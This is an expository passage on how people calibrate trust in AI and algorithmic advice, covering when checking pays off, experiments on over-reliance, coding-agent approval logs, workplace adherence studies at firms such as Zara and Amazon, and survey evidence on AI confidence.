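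In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, an aid told pilots whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. Compared with having no aid, the pilots made more correct decisions when it was right but did worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel signs in the aircraft's behaviour that contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

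A planner with one letter to send will probably read it. If she has 40 to send before noon, reading each one leaves her less time for everything else.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less is often sensible. A check is worth making when

cost of the check < error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of a missed error

Suppose checking a sales forecast properly takes €8 worth of the planner's time, and a bad forecast that she misses costs €60. If the forecast is wrong in 20% of weeks and her checks catch every error, each check saves an average of 0.2 × 60 = €12, so she should check. If the supplier improves the software until the forecast is wrong in only 10% of weeks, each check saves an average of €6, less than the €8 it costs, so she should stop checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 8 / 60, or about 13%.

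An average error rate can hide a better plan. In the earlier example, the forecast was wrong in 10% of ordinary weeks and 50% of promotion weeks, with a promotion one week in four. Over four typical weeks, her options cost:

- €48 in missed errors if she checks nothing
- €32 in time if she checks every forecast
- €26 if she checks only the promotion week (€8 for the check and three ordinary weeks at €6 each)

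She should therefore check one forecast in four. Skipping the other three would save the wholesaler money, though a manager who saw only that she had stopped checking them might call her complacent.

Checks are worth less when they are inattentive. If she catches only half the errors, checking every forecast saves €6 a week but costs €8, so she would do better to check fewer forecasts more carefully. The students in Berlin who opened the right readings without noticing what they showed also spent time on checks that gained them little.

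The rule also explains some neglect that has nothing to do with trust. The planner spends her own time on a check, but the wholesaler pays for the spoiled yoghurt. If a bad order causes her only €10 worth of trouble, a check saves her €2 on average when the error rate is 20%. She may therefore skip the check even if she knows exactly how unreliable the forecast is. An employer who wants more checking would then have to give her time for it, because she would learn nothing new from a warning about the software.

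The Berlin students checked diagnoses less completely when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, but completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to operate the system.

### Better AI and less effort

The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua put the same trade-off into a mathematical model and tested it on recruiters. In the model, a person sees the machine's advice, works out the chance that following it would be a mistake, and checks it only if that chance is high enough to justify the effort. As the machine improves, the person checks fewer cases and so misses some of its remaining errors.

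Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job applicants were good enough at mathematics to be interviewed. The applications described real people whose ability an international survey had measured, so each one had a correct answer. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 that counted towards the results. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

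| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Lower quality | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Higher quality | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored higher, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

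"Falling asleep" is a misleading description of these results. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while the worse AI made recruiters work harder. Recruiters with the better AI could have reached about 85% accuracy by accepting all its recommendations. They reached 74% because they relied on it too little, rejecting too many of its correct recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to a system's reliability, but it is weak evidence that this does harm, so it does little to justify buying worse software.

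Experience also mattered, though this comparison is less precise. The worse AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who reported a lot of hiring experience and by 0.4 points among the rest. With the perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained less (10.9 points against 16.8) because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgment. Dell'Acqua concludes that experts have more to add when a system is imperfect, but also more to lose by interfering when it is perfect.

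### Why rare errors stay hidden

The planner needs to know the error rate to use the rule about checking, and for letters she learns it mainly by checking. Suppose she starts with the belief from the Beta-Bernoulli model, as if she had already seen eight good letters and two bad ones. She checks one letter in five, catches any error in those, and counts the rest as successes. The table shows when her belief first rises above the assistant's true reliability, and when she has at least an even chance of having found an error.

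| True reliability | Letters until she trusts it too much, if she finds no error | Letters until an even chance of having found an error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 35 |
| 95% | 31 | 69 |
| 99% | 191 | 347 |

When an AI assistant is more reliable, a worker's trust in it takes longer to become excessive, and she takes longer to discover that it has. If she read every letter the assistant wrote, she would have an even chance of finding an error within 7 letters at 90% reliability and within 69 at 99%. If she checked only a fifth of the letters, finding an error would take about five times as long.

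A record without mistakes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the assistant makes a mistake in 1% of letters, there is a 37% chance that 100 carefully checked letters contain none. It takes about 300 checked letters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

This hardly matters for routine letters. If 1% of them contain an error and each error costs €60, checking a letter is worth 60 cents on average, so she is right not to spend €8 on it. But if a wrong clause in a yearly supply contract would cost €10,000, checking the contract is worth €100 at the same error rate. Excess trust does the most damage when workers get used to skipping checks on frequent tasks, where errors cost little, and then skip them on a rare task where an error costs a lot.

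### An assistant that is consistently wrong

Frequent errors can also stay hidden if people never learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered.

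Some students saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many agreed with the assistant at the end of the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about a question the students had been unsure about. In the third, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Persuaded after four conversations with right advice | Persuaded after four with wrong advice |
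|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (38% against 48%, a gap that could be due to chance). The third experiment is the most convincing, because the researchers chose at random who got feedback. In that experiment, students who saw only a one-line hint from the AI followed it much less often than students who had a conversation with the AI (17% against 42%).

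Feedback reduced excessive trust but did not eliminate it. In the first experiment, students had seen the assistant fail four times on questions with only two possible answers, so the obvious strategy was to choose the opposite of whatever it recommended. Yet 61% still came to agree with its recommendation.

Students relied on the assistant heavily from the first conversation, and without feedback their reliance did not clearly rise or fall over the next few, so use did not create this trust. Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. In their fourth experiment, people also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). People who already use chatbots may start out trusting them too much, and continued use may fail to correct this.

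Some students in the second experiment seem to have noticed that something was wrong. They rated the always-wrong assistant as making errors more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed both equally. A survey of trust would have overstated their caution.

The conditions were harder than in most jobs. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong and told a persuasive model to defend false answers, whereas assistants at work are usually right and have no such instructions. Five short conversations also can't show what happens over months. Still, the planner is in a similar position when she asks her assistant about food-labelling law because she doesn't know the answer.

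### How users of coding agents change their supervision

Logs from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, show how people use it over hundreds of sessions. The agent writes and runs software on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask permission before each action. Anthropic published an analysis of the logs in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, puts the figure at more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

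Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. This looks more like a new way of supervising than complacency, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. It can be a better use of attention, for the same reason that the planner does better to check only promotion weeks.

The rise in interruptions could have occurred even if users were watching the agent less closely. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent. People who reach 750 sessions may also be more skilled than those who gave up earlier, or give the agent harder work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) describes the shift away from approving every action as "a steady accumulation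 of trust", but adds that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

Approval rates also don't show whether users trust an AI system too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those 10 and 20 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as an inattentive user who refuses 30 harmless ones and approves all the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that auto mode, which replaces manual review, did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Now that auto mode is the default on most plans, a session without manual approvals is weak evidence of trust, since the user may never have changed the setting.

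Complacency would show up as missed errors, which these figures don't count. Anthropic could measure it by occasionally inserting a safe test request that a careful user should refuse, then comparing how often people with ten sessions and people with 750 refuse it. The tests would also make users more careful if the Berlin results carry over, since students there kept checking for the rest of the session after one visible failure.

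## What do workers do over months of real use?

Many workplace systems log each recommendation and what the worker did next, so researchers can track adherence over months. The patterns differ between workplaces. Customer support agents followed an AI's suggestions more as time went on, while a platform's recommendations lost their influence on grocery delivery workers. Managers at the clothing chain Zara kept overriding a pricing system that had raised revenue in a trial. The logs rarely record why a worker followed or rejected a recommendation, and distrust is only one possible reason for an override.

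### Support agents who followed an AI more over time

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents working for a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. On average, the assistant increased the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The company began piloting the assistant in August 2020, so the suggestions came from a language model much weaker than the models of 2026.

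The AI company that supplied the assistant counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. By this measure, agents followed 38% of suggestions on average (the paper also gives 35%), and the middle half of the monthly rates ran from 23% to 50%. Actual reliance was probably higher, because the measure could miss agents who put a suggestion's idea in their own words.

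| Group of agents | Adherence at first | Next few months |
|---|---|---|
| Highest third in the first month | just over 50% | stayed level |
| Lowest third in the first month | under 20% | rose by more than half |
| In the job for over a year | 30% | rose fastest, and caught up by month five |
| In the job for under three months | 37% | rose |
| Each level of skill | similar across levels | rose |

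The paper also puts the lowest third at "just over half" by month five, which would be a much larger increase. Some of that group's rise would have happened anyway, since agents who follow few suggestions in the first month just because of the chats they happened to get will tend to move back towards their usual rate. The highest third should have fallen back for the same reason, but it held steady. The rise also appeared when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with their own averages, so it can't be due only to reluctant agents leaving.

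Agents who followed more suggestions gained more from the assistant. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed suggestions least often in the first month, and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed them most often. This doesn't prove that following suggestions caused the extra gain, since the agents the assistant helped most may have had the best reason to follow it.

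The most skilled agents increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else, but they solved no more problems per hour. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have relied on the AI too much because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one. Their rising adherence may therefore have meant worse calibration. Their reliance could also make the assistant worse later, because the supplier trained it on top agents' conversations.

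### Learning to think like the system

The support agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When the AI stopped working for a few minutes or hours, agents who had followed it closely from the start still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had often ignored it did not, even after months of access. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

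An agent who ignores a suggestion never finds out how the customer would have reacted to it. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which people who avoid a tool stop seeing its successes, but here the agent also misses the chance to learn from the tool.

*The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes similar learning in six studies that used experimental tasks rather than workplace records. Participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own, with feedback on how accurate both had been. Over three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied more on its advice, and their accuracy improved. But their final ratings stayed too close to their own first estimates. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

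Some participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when that rating was close to its advice, and tended to go back to their own judgement when the two conflicted. Giving the planner last year's sales figures might therefore make her follow the software more in ordinary weeks and less in unusual ones.

People who learn from a system can appear to rely on it less. Suppose the planner first estimates 40 crates, sees the software's forecast of 60 and orders 50, a weight on advice of 0.5. Six months later, she has learned to allow for hot weather as the software does. Her first estimate is now 56, the forecast is still 60, and she orders 57. Her weight on advice has halved to (57 − 56) / (60 − 56) = 0.25, although her order is much closer to the forecast. Researchers who track only the weight would think she was losing trust.

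### Delivery workers who outgrew recommendations

In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) analysed 1.2 million grocery and retail orders that 5,292 gig workers completed in New York City over a year. Workers chose orders from a list, shopped for the goods, delivered them and were paid per order. The platform recommended some orders in a separate tab, based partly on the worker's location and past performance.

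To measure the influence of a recommendation, Jiang and Sinchaisri compared each order a worker chose with the others available in the hour before. They used a multinomial logit model, which gives every available order a score V based on features such as its pay, whether the worker knows the store, and whether the platform recommended it. The probability of choosing order j is then

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

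Suppose two orders are identical except that the platform recommends one, which adds 0.7 to its score. The worker is then about twice as likely to choose the recommended order (exp(0.7) ≈ 2). If the recommendation adds nothing, the worker is equally likely to choose either order.

Among workers who completed at least 129 orders during the year, a recommendation clearly made an order more attractive during roughly their first 50 orders, but had no clear effect after that. This drop occurred within the same group of workers, so it was not caused by those who followed recommendations most leaving. Workers who completed between 13 and 128 orders were less influenced by recommendations at the beginning than those who stayed longer.

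Experienced workers may still have chosen many recommended orders for their pay or location, without caring that the platform had recommended them. The support-agent study counted how often people's actions matched the AI's suggestions, while this one isolated the influence of the recommendation itself. That difference partly explains why the two trends run in opposite directions. A support agent could, in principle, match more suggestions each month simply by learning to write like the AI.

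Experienced delivery workers had better information of their own to use instead of the recommendations. They strongly preferred stores they already knew, where they could find items faster. New workers became more punctual over roughly their first 350 orders. This improvement fits the idea that they were right to rely more on themselves, but it doesn't show that ignoring recommendations caused it.

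The same workers kept using another of the platform's algorithms, which paired orders for delivery in a single trip. More than half of the orders the longest-serving group completed came from these pairs. Workers who completed between 13 and 128 orders put together their own combinations more often. Jiang and Sinchaisri take this as a sign that long-serving workers had made the platform's pairs part of their routine. But about 60% of all orders came in such pairs, so even a worker choosing at random would have taken many of them.

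### Managers who kept to their own methods

Zara's managers overrode many of the prices that software recommended for clearance sales because they were still following an old rule, according to *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023). One manager per country sets the price cuts during these sales, usually every week. The software, designed to recommend the prices that would bring in the most revenue, raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010. IESE, the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, reports that managers cut prices when the software recommended leaving them alone, or cut them further than it advised.

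Before the software arrived, managers looked mainly at how long the stock would take to sell out, and data from seven sales campaigns suggest that they kept doing so. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week of expected stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability of an override and a 10.8% increase in the size of the change. A manager with a lot of unsold stock may want to clear it even if a smaller price cut would earn more.

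Zara later changed what managers saw on the screen. It first added the revenue figure that the software was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect on adherence. It then added a reference point so managers could tell whether the figure was good or bad. After both changes, adherence among franchise managers rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4% to about 56%. The algorithm had not changed, so managers probably made some of the earlier overrides because they didn't understand what its recommendations were meant to achieve.

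*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment at a Japanese vending-machine business, where software advised workers on which drinks to put in each machine. The workers had a financial incentive to raise sales, but on average they were reluctant to follow the advice. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, workers gave the extra work as their main reason, and high performers were more likely than others to ignore the advice.

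Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how well new products would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Some workers, especially high performers, became more willing to follow the algorithm. This may be because it now included what they knew about their machines, or because they liked being consulted. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask all workers for predictions, use only half the workers' predictions, and tell each worker whether theirs were used.

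Workers also tended to use the advice on machines whose sales varied a lot and to avoid using it on busy ones. This is a cautious way to test a new system, because a bad choice of drinks costs more in a busy machine, and a worker's own judgement is less dependable when sales are unpredictable.

### Amazon's staffing software

In July 2026, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and messages, that some Amazon warehouse managers were overriding software that decides where staff should work. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) describes one of the tools, which checks staffing every few minutes and identifies workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones.

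BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers told Business Insider the software might take people away from urgent work. One complained that it did not allow for individual employees' strengths and weaknesses. But managers also had an interest in keeping more staff than they needed, because losing people could make their own area less productive even if the warehouse as a whole ran better.

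According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's fuller account of the report, some managers asked engineers to switch the software off, and Amazon's documents described others altering time records to hide extra hours. Amazon concluded in one document that good recommendations were not enough without a way to enforce them. A spokesperson disputed the report's premise and said the company was testing the tools at only a few US sites, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor lasting.

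The evidence from Amazon is much weaker than the evidence from Zara or the support agents. It comes from selected messages and documents that show why some managers overrode the software, but not what share of its recommendations they rejected or whether that share changed.

### When following the advice saves effort

Adherence was generally higher where following the advice made the worker's job easier:

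| Study | What following the advice involved | Adherence or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Using a ready-made reply | Rose over five months |
| Jiang and Sinchaisri | Choosing a recommended order instead of another | Influence disappeared after about 50 orders |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Giving up a familiar pricing rule | Under half among franchises, then rose after the screen changed |
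| Kawaguchi | Extra work changing the drinks in machines | Low, then higher with workers' predictions included |

New delivery workers can save time by picking orders from the recommended tab. Once they know the stores and can judge an order at a glance, the tab saves them little time. Support agents, however, still have to reply to every message, so ready-made replies remain useful even after years in the job.

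This may also explain why time pressure increases adherence in some jobs and reduces it in others. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022) found that people in a laboratory experiment on serving customers relied more on an algorithm when they had more customers. The effect grew over time, because busier participants used the algorithm more often and got more feedback about it. At Zara-owned stores, however, each extra price a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% increase in the probability of an override. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency in the other direction.

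A possible explanation for these results is that busy people choose whichever method is easier for them. In the experiment, following the algorithm's advice was easier. Managers of Zara's own stores may have found their old rule easier because it merged products into fewer price categories, which left fewer decisions to make. Franchise managers may have found it easier to leave the extra work to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not test why the two groups of managers differed.

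High adherence also doesn't guarantee faster work. A later version of the laboratory study, *Algorithm Reliance*, compared a better and a worse algorithm under light and heavy customer loads (with roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*). People followed the advice more when the algorithm was better and when they had more customers. But they served customers faster than people with no algorithm only when they had both the better algorithm and the heavy load, even though working faster would have benefited them in every condition.

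A worker who thinks for a minute before accepting a recommendation has the same adherence rate as one who accepts it at once. Logs that include the time of each decision can show this hesitation. Speed alone is ambiguous, though, because a quick decision may come from well-founded trust, complacency or a queue of waiting customers.

### Incentives, feedback and fear of replacement

Whether advice helps the worker can matter as much as whether it is accurate. A delivery platform wants every order delivered, including badly paid ones, while each worker wants the easy orders that pay the most. Jiang and Sinchaisri say that the recommendations partly reflected the platform's considerations, such as patterns in demand. An experienced worker could therefore think them accurate for the platform's purposes but still have good reason to choose something else.

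Financial incentives don't always solve this problem. The vending-machine workers earned more if sales rose, but they had to do the extra work themselves. Like the planner whose checks take up her own time but mainly save the wholesaler money, they may reasonably ignore advice even if they are certain it is right. Paying workers for the extra time would probably help more than proving that the algorithm is accurate.

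Feedback explains the overrides at Zara better than conflicting incentives, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say did not cause them. A support agent sees within minutes how a customer responds to a suggested reply. A pricing manager who overrides a recommendation sees what the product earned at the chosen price, but not what it would have earned at the recommended one. The reference point on Zara's screen could not show managers that result, but it did give them a way to judge revenue as well as remaining stock.

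Fear of replacement could also lead workers to reject good advice, but none of these studies measured it. The support agents had some reason to worry, because the AI learned from their conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that the company might later develop systems to replace them. Their adherence still rose, and they may have been unaware of the risk or cared more about the daily benefit of an easier job. Amazon's managers stood to lose some of their authority if the company enforced the software's decisions, but the published accounts don't establish that this was why they resisted.

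### Telling a good override from a bad one

A low adherence rate may just mean that the software is missing something workers know. At warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm told packers which box to use, but packers sometimes switched to a larger one. Sun and colleagues built a version that predicted when packers would do this and adjusted its recommendation in advance. Among the packages it targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%.

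Adherence rose at Alibaba because the recommendations changed, and packers didn't need to trust the algorithm more. But the new version may sometimes recommend a bigger box than the goods need, since packers using the old version had not switched to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages.

To judge an override, researchers have to compare its result with what the recommendation would have achieved. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a retailer that sells nearly half a million parts but can fit only about 25,000 in an average store. A model recommends which ones to stock. In one product category, managers overrode the model about 48% of the time. Of all their decisions, 53% were right, either because they correctly left a recommendation alone or because they changed it in the right direction.

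These two percentages are not enough to show whether the overrides helped. Out of 100 decisions, managers accepted 52 recommendations and overrode 48, and 53 of the final decisions were right. Those 53 could be all 52 acceptances and one override, or all 48 overrides and five acceptances. If each decision was simply whether to stock a part, an override was right only when the model was wrong, so the managers did better than the model alone only if at least 25 of their 48 overrides were right.

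Counting overrides as right or wrong is less useful when the size of the change matters. Suppose the software forecasts 60 crates and the planner orders 80. If 72 sell, she was right that the forecast was too low, and her error is 8 crates instead of the software's 12. If 68 sell, she was still right about the direction, but her error is 12 instead of 8. She knew something useful in both cases, but in the second she raised the order too far to improve on the forecast.

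For a whole year of orders, let e be sales minus the software's forecast, and let a be the planner's order minus the forecast. The software's squared error in a given week is e², and hers is (e − a)². By overriding, she reduces the squared error by

e² − (e − a)² = 2ea − a²

Averaged over the year, this is positive if

c = average of (e × a) / average of a² > 0.5

In the week when 72 crates sold, c was (12 × 20) / 20² = 0.6, so the override helped. In the week when 68 sold, it was 0.4, so the override did harm. A negative c over a year would mean her changes usually went in the wrong direction. If c is between 0 and 0.5, she has useful information but makes her changes too large, and her employer should encourage smaller changes instead of banning overrides. If her c were 0.4, she would do best to make each change 40% as large.

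This calculation treats an unsold crate and a missing crate as equally bad, which may be wrong for fresh food. It also requires knowing how much would have sold, and sales can't show that in weeks when the shelf was empty.

Researchers have not found a single rule for which overrides help. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which overriding a system's recommendations helped only if the changes were small, another in which it helped only if they were large, and several that linked overrides to worse results. Small changes may be well-informed corrections or needless adjustments. A large change is more likely to have a specific reason, such as a school closure, but it does more damage if that reason is mistaken.

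Recommendations about prices and staffing are harder to assess than forecasts because the decision changes the outcome. If an Amazon manager keeps ten people in an area where the software recommended seven, nobody learns how seven would have coped. Amazon wrote in one document that it could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. But if it enforced all of them, it would no longer learn when managers had been right to object.

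Amazon could ask managers to record the staffing they wanted for every shift, then choose at random whether to use their number or the software's. Comparing the shifts where the two disagreed would show which number worked better, and for which kinds of shift. Managers would need a way to stop dangerous decisions, and Amazon would have to measure the results for the whole warehouse, since keeping extra people in one area can leave another short.

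## Why do surveys show AI use at work rising while confidence falls?

Recent surveys seem to show workers' use of AI rising while their confidence falls. ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Barometer* (2026), a survey of 13,918 workers in 19 countries, reported that regular use of AI at work had risen by 13% in a year, to 45% of workers, while confidence in using technology had fallen by 18%. Angelo (2026) covered the results for Fortune in *AI adoption is accelerating, but confidence is collapsing*, under the headline "The more workers use AI, the less they trust it".

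ManpowerGroup did not ask about trust in its survey, and it had changed the question since the previous year. If workers did trust AI less while using it more, that would be hard to reconcile with the finding that people use a system more when they trust it more.

### What "confidence" meant

The barometer counts workers who say they are "confident" or "very confident" in using certain technology:

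| Edition | Technology named in the question | Confident workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "the latest technology available in their industry" | 78% |
| 2025 | "the latest technology available in their industry" | 78% |
| 2026 | "the AI and advancing technology available in their industry" | 64% |

Both versions measure how well workers think they can use the technology, not how well they think it works. The planner might believe that her forecasting software is excellent but feel unsure how to use its menus. Or she might be an expert user who knows not to rely on it during promotions. Her answer also wouldn't measure self-confidence in Lee and Moray's sense, which is confidence in doing the job without the software.

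Confidence stayed at 78% for two editions, then fell by 14 percentage points (a relative drop of 18%) in the year the question first named AI. A warehouse worker who is comfortable with a barcode scanner but has never used a chatbot could truthfully say yes in 2025 and no in 2026. ManpowerGroup itself attributes the decline to "new questions about AI proficiency". The barometer's index of overall worker confidence also fell, from 76% to 73%. That index averages four questions, and the other three hardly changed, so nearly all of its fall comes from the reworded question too.

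In its announcement of the UK results, ManpowerGroup (2026) describes an 18-point fall in confidence in AI use, from 81% to 63%, but the 81% came from the older question, which did not mention AI.

Mara Stefan, a ManpowerGroup vice-president, told Angelo that employers were giving workers AI tools "without training, context, or support". This may well explain why many workers lack confidence, but it explains a sudden fall less well, because the share of workers with recent training was 44% in both years. A constant lack of training could still matter more as more people start using AI.

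The differences between countries also fit the headline poorly. India had the highest rate of regular AI use (77%), and 90% of its workers were confident using the technology.

Some of the 14-point fall may still reflect a real drop in confidence. ManpowerGroup could test this by asking half of its next sample the old question and the other half the new one. If 78% still said yes to the old question, the wording would explain the whole fall.

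### Surveys with other questions

Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* (2026) found almost no change in how British workers feel about AI. Of the 2,900 full-time workers surveyed, 58% were optimistic about AI at work, compared with 56% in 2025. If the 2025 sample was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap. The share who felt overwhelmed by the pace of AI development remained at 61%.

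63% of the British workers sometimes chose not to use AI tools when they were available. Their most common worries were becoming dependent on AI (42%) and losing skills (35%), while 28% worried about errors and their ability to spot them. Choosing not to use AI is weak evidence of distrust, because a worker who writes her own reports to stay in practice may still trust the AI completely.

Public attitudes toward AI became more negative after the generative AI boom, according to *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025). The share of responses calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% before the boom to 30% after it, and acceptance fell in five of seven scenarios. The scenarios included setting insurance premiums and detecting fake news. These answers are weak evidence about trust in AI tools at work, because someone can use a chatbot all day and still object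 to an algorithm setting their insurance premiums.

One kind of trust can also rise while another falls. In a small three-wave study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable but grew more cautious about the safety of their data. If they had been asked only whether they "trusted AI", their reported trust might have risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on whether they were thinking of reliability or data safety.

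The same study shows why two surveys are a weak basis for a trend. In the first wave, 67% of participants called a certain use of AI cheating, compared with 39% in the second and 70% in the third. A researcher with only two consecutive waves would have reported a sharp fall or a sharp rise, depending on which two. The percentages suggest that only about 20 people answered each time, so much of this movement may be chance.

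### Following the same people

The best evidence that people become more reluctant about AI comes from a study that questioned the same Americans up to six times over ten months. According to an abstract published by the podcast network WRKdefined, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more were more willing to delegate and disclose.

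The abstract doesn't name the group of participants, but the group closely matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes six waves of questions whose main topics include delegation and disclosure. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, reports that the waves took place between September 2024 and July 2025 and that the first had 1,007 participants.

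Most yearly surveys question a new sample each time, so a lower average can mean that people changed their minds or that the survey reached different people. A panel removes the second possibility as long as researchers compare each person with their own earlier answers. It also measures change more precisely, because lasting differences between people cancel out. With *n* people in each survey, the standard error of the average change (its typical error due to chance) is

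separate samples: σ × √(2 / n)

same people: σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ) / n)

Here σ measures how much answers vary from person to person, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. If ρ is 0.7, surveying the same 500 people twice measures change as precisely as surveying two separate samples of about 1,670 people each (500 / 0.3).

However, the panel lost many participants. Henestrosa counts 514 in the sixth wave, about half of those who started, and Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, counts 434. Those who remained were slightly older on average. If people who were becoming keener on AI were more likely to leave, the decline among those who stayed would exaggerate the overall change. But if about half left, as Henestrosa's count indicates, the overall average would have stayed level only if they became more willing by about as much as the others became less willing, which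 seems unlikely.

A panel also can't show by itself why people changed. News stories about AI reached heavy and light users alike, and answering the same questions every two months may have made people think harder about what they tell a chatbot. The participants were mostly people who already used AI, so the results may not apply to workers whose employers have just given it to them. The definition of AI given to participants was also broad, and in IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* it included Siri and Alexa as well as systems such as ChatGPT.

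### Five explanations and what they predict

Several things could make trust fall while use grows, and each would leave a different pattern in the data:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Reluctant people join the early enthusiasts | Average trust among users falls, but individuals do not change their minds |
| Experience corrects high expectations | The same people's trust falls, especially if they use AI often and expected a lot |
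| People try harder tasks | Overall trust falls, but trust in AI for any one task does not |
| Employers require use | People with little trust keep using AI, mainly where they have no choice |
| People distrust AI companies | Willingness to share data falls, but belief in the AI's accuracy does not |

New users can greatly change the results of surveys that question only users. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that 61% of people who use generative AI at work have done so for at least a year, so about 39% are newer. If the long-standing users rate their trust at 7 out of 10, as they did last year, and the newer ones rate theirs at 5.5, the average is now 0.61 × 7 + 0.39 × 5.5 = 6.4. The average has fallen by 0.6 points even though no one has changed their mind.

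This can't explain the other results, however. ManpowerGroup reports confidence for all workers, so people who started using AI during the year were already in the population it surveys. If the 13% rise in use is relative, like the 18% fall in confidence, regular use went from about 40% to 45% of workers. Even if all of those new users had lost their confidence, overall confidence would have fallen by only about 5 points, not 14. New users also can't have caused the decline in the IWM panel if, as the abstract implies, the same people became less willing.

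If reluctant newcomers are causing the fall in trust among users, the fall should slow soon because fewer newcomers are joining. Only 12% of the workplace users in the PYMNTS survey had started in the past six months, compared with about 27% in the six months before that.

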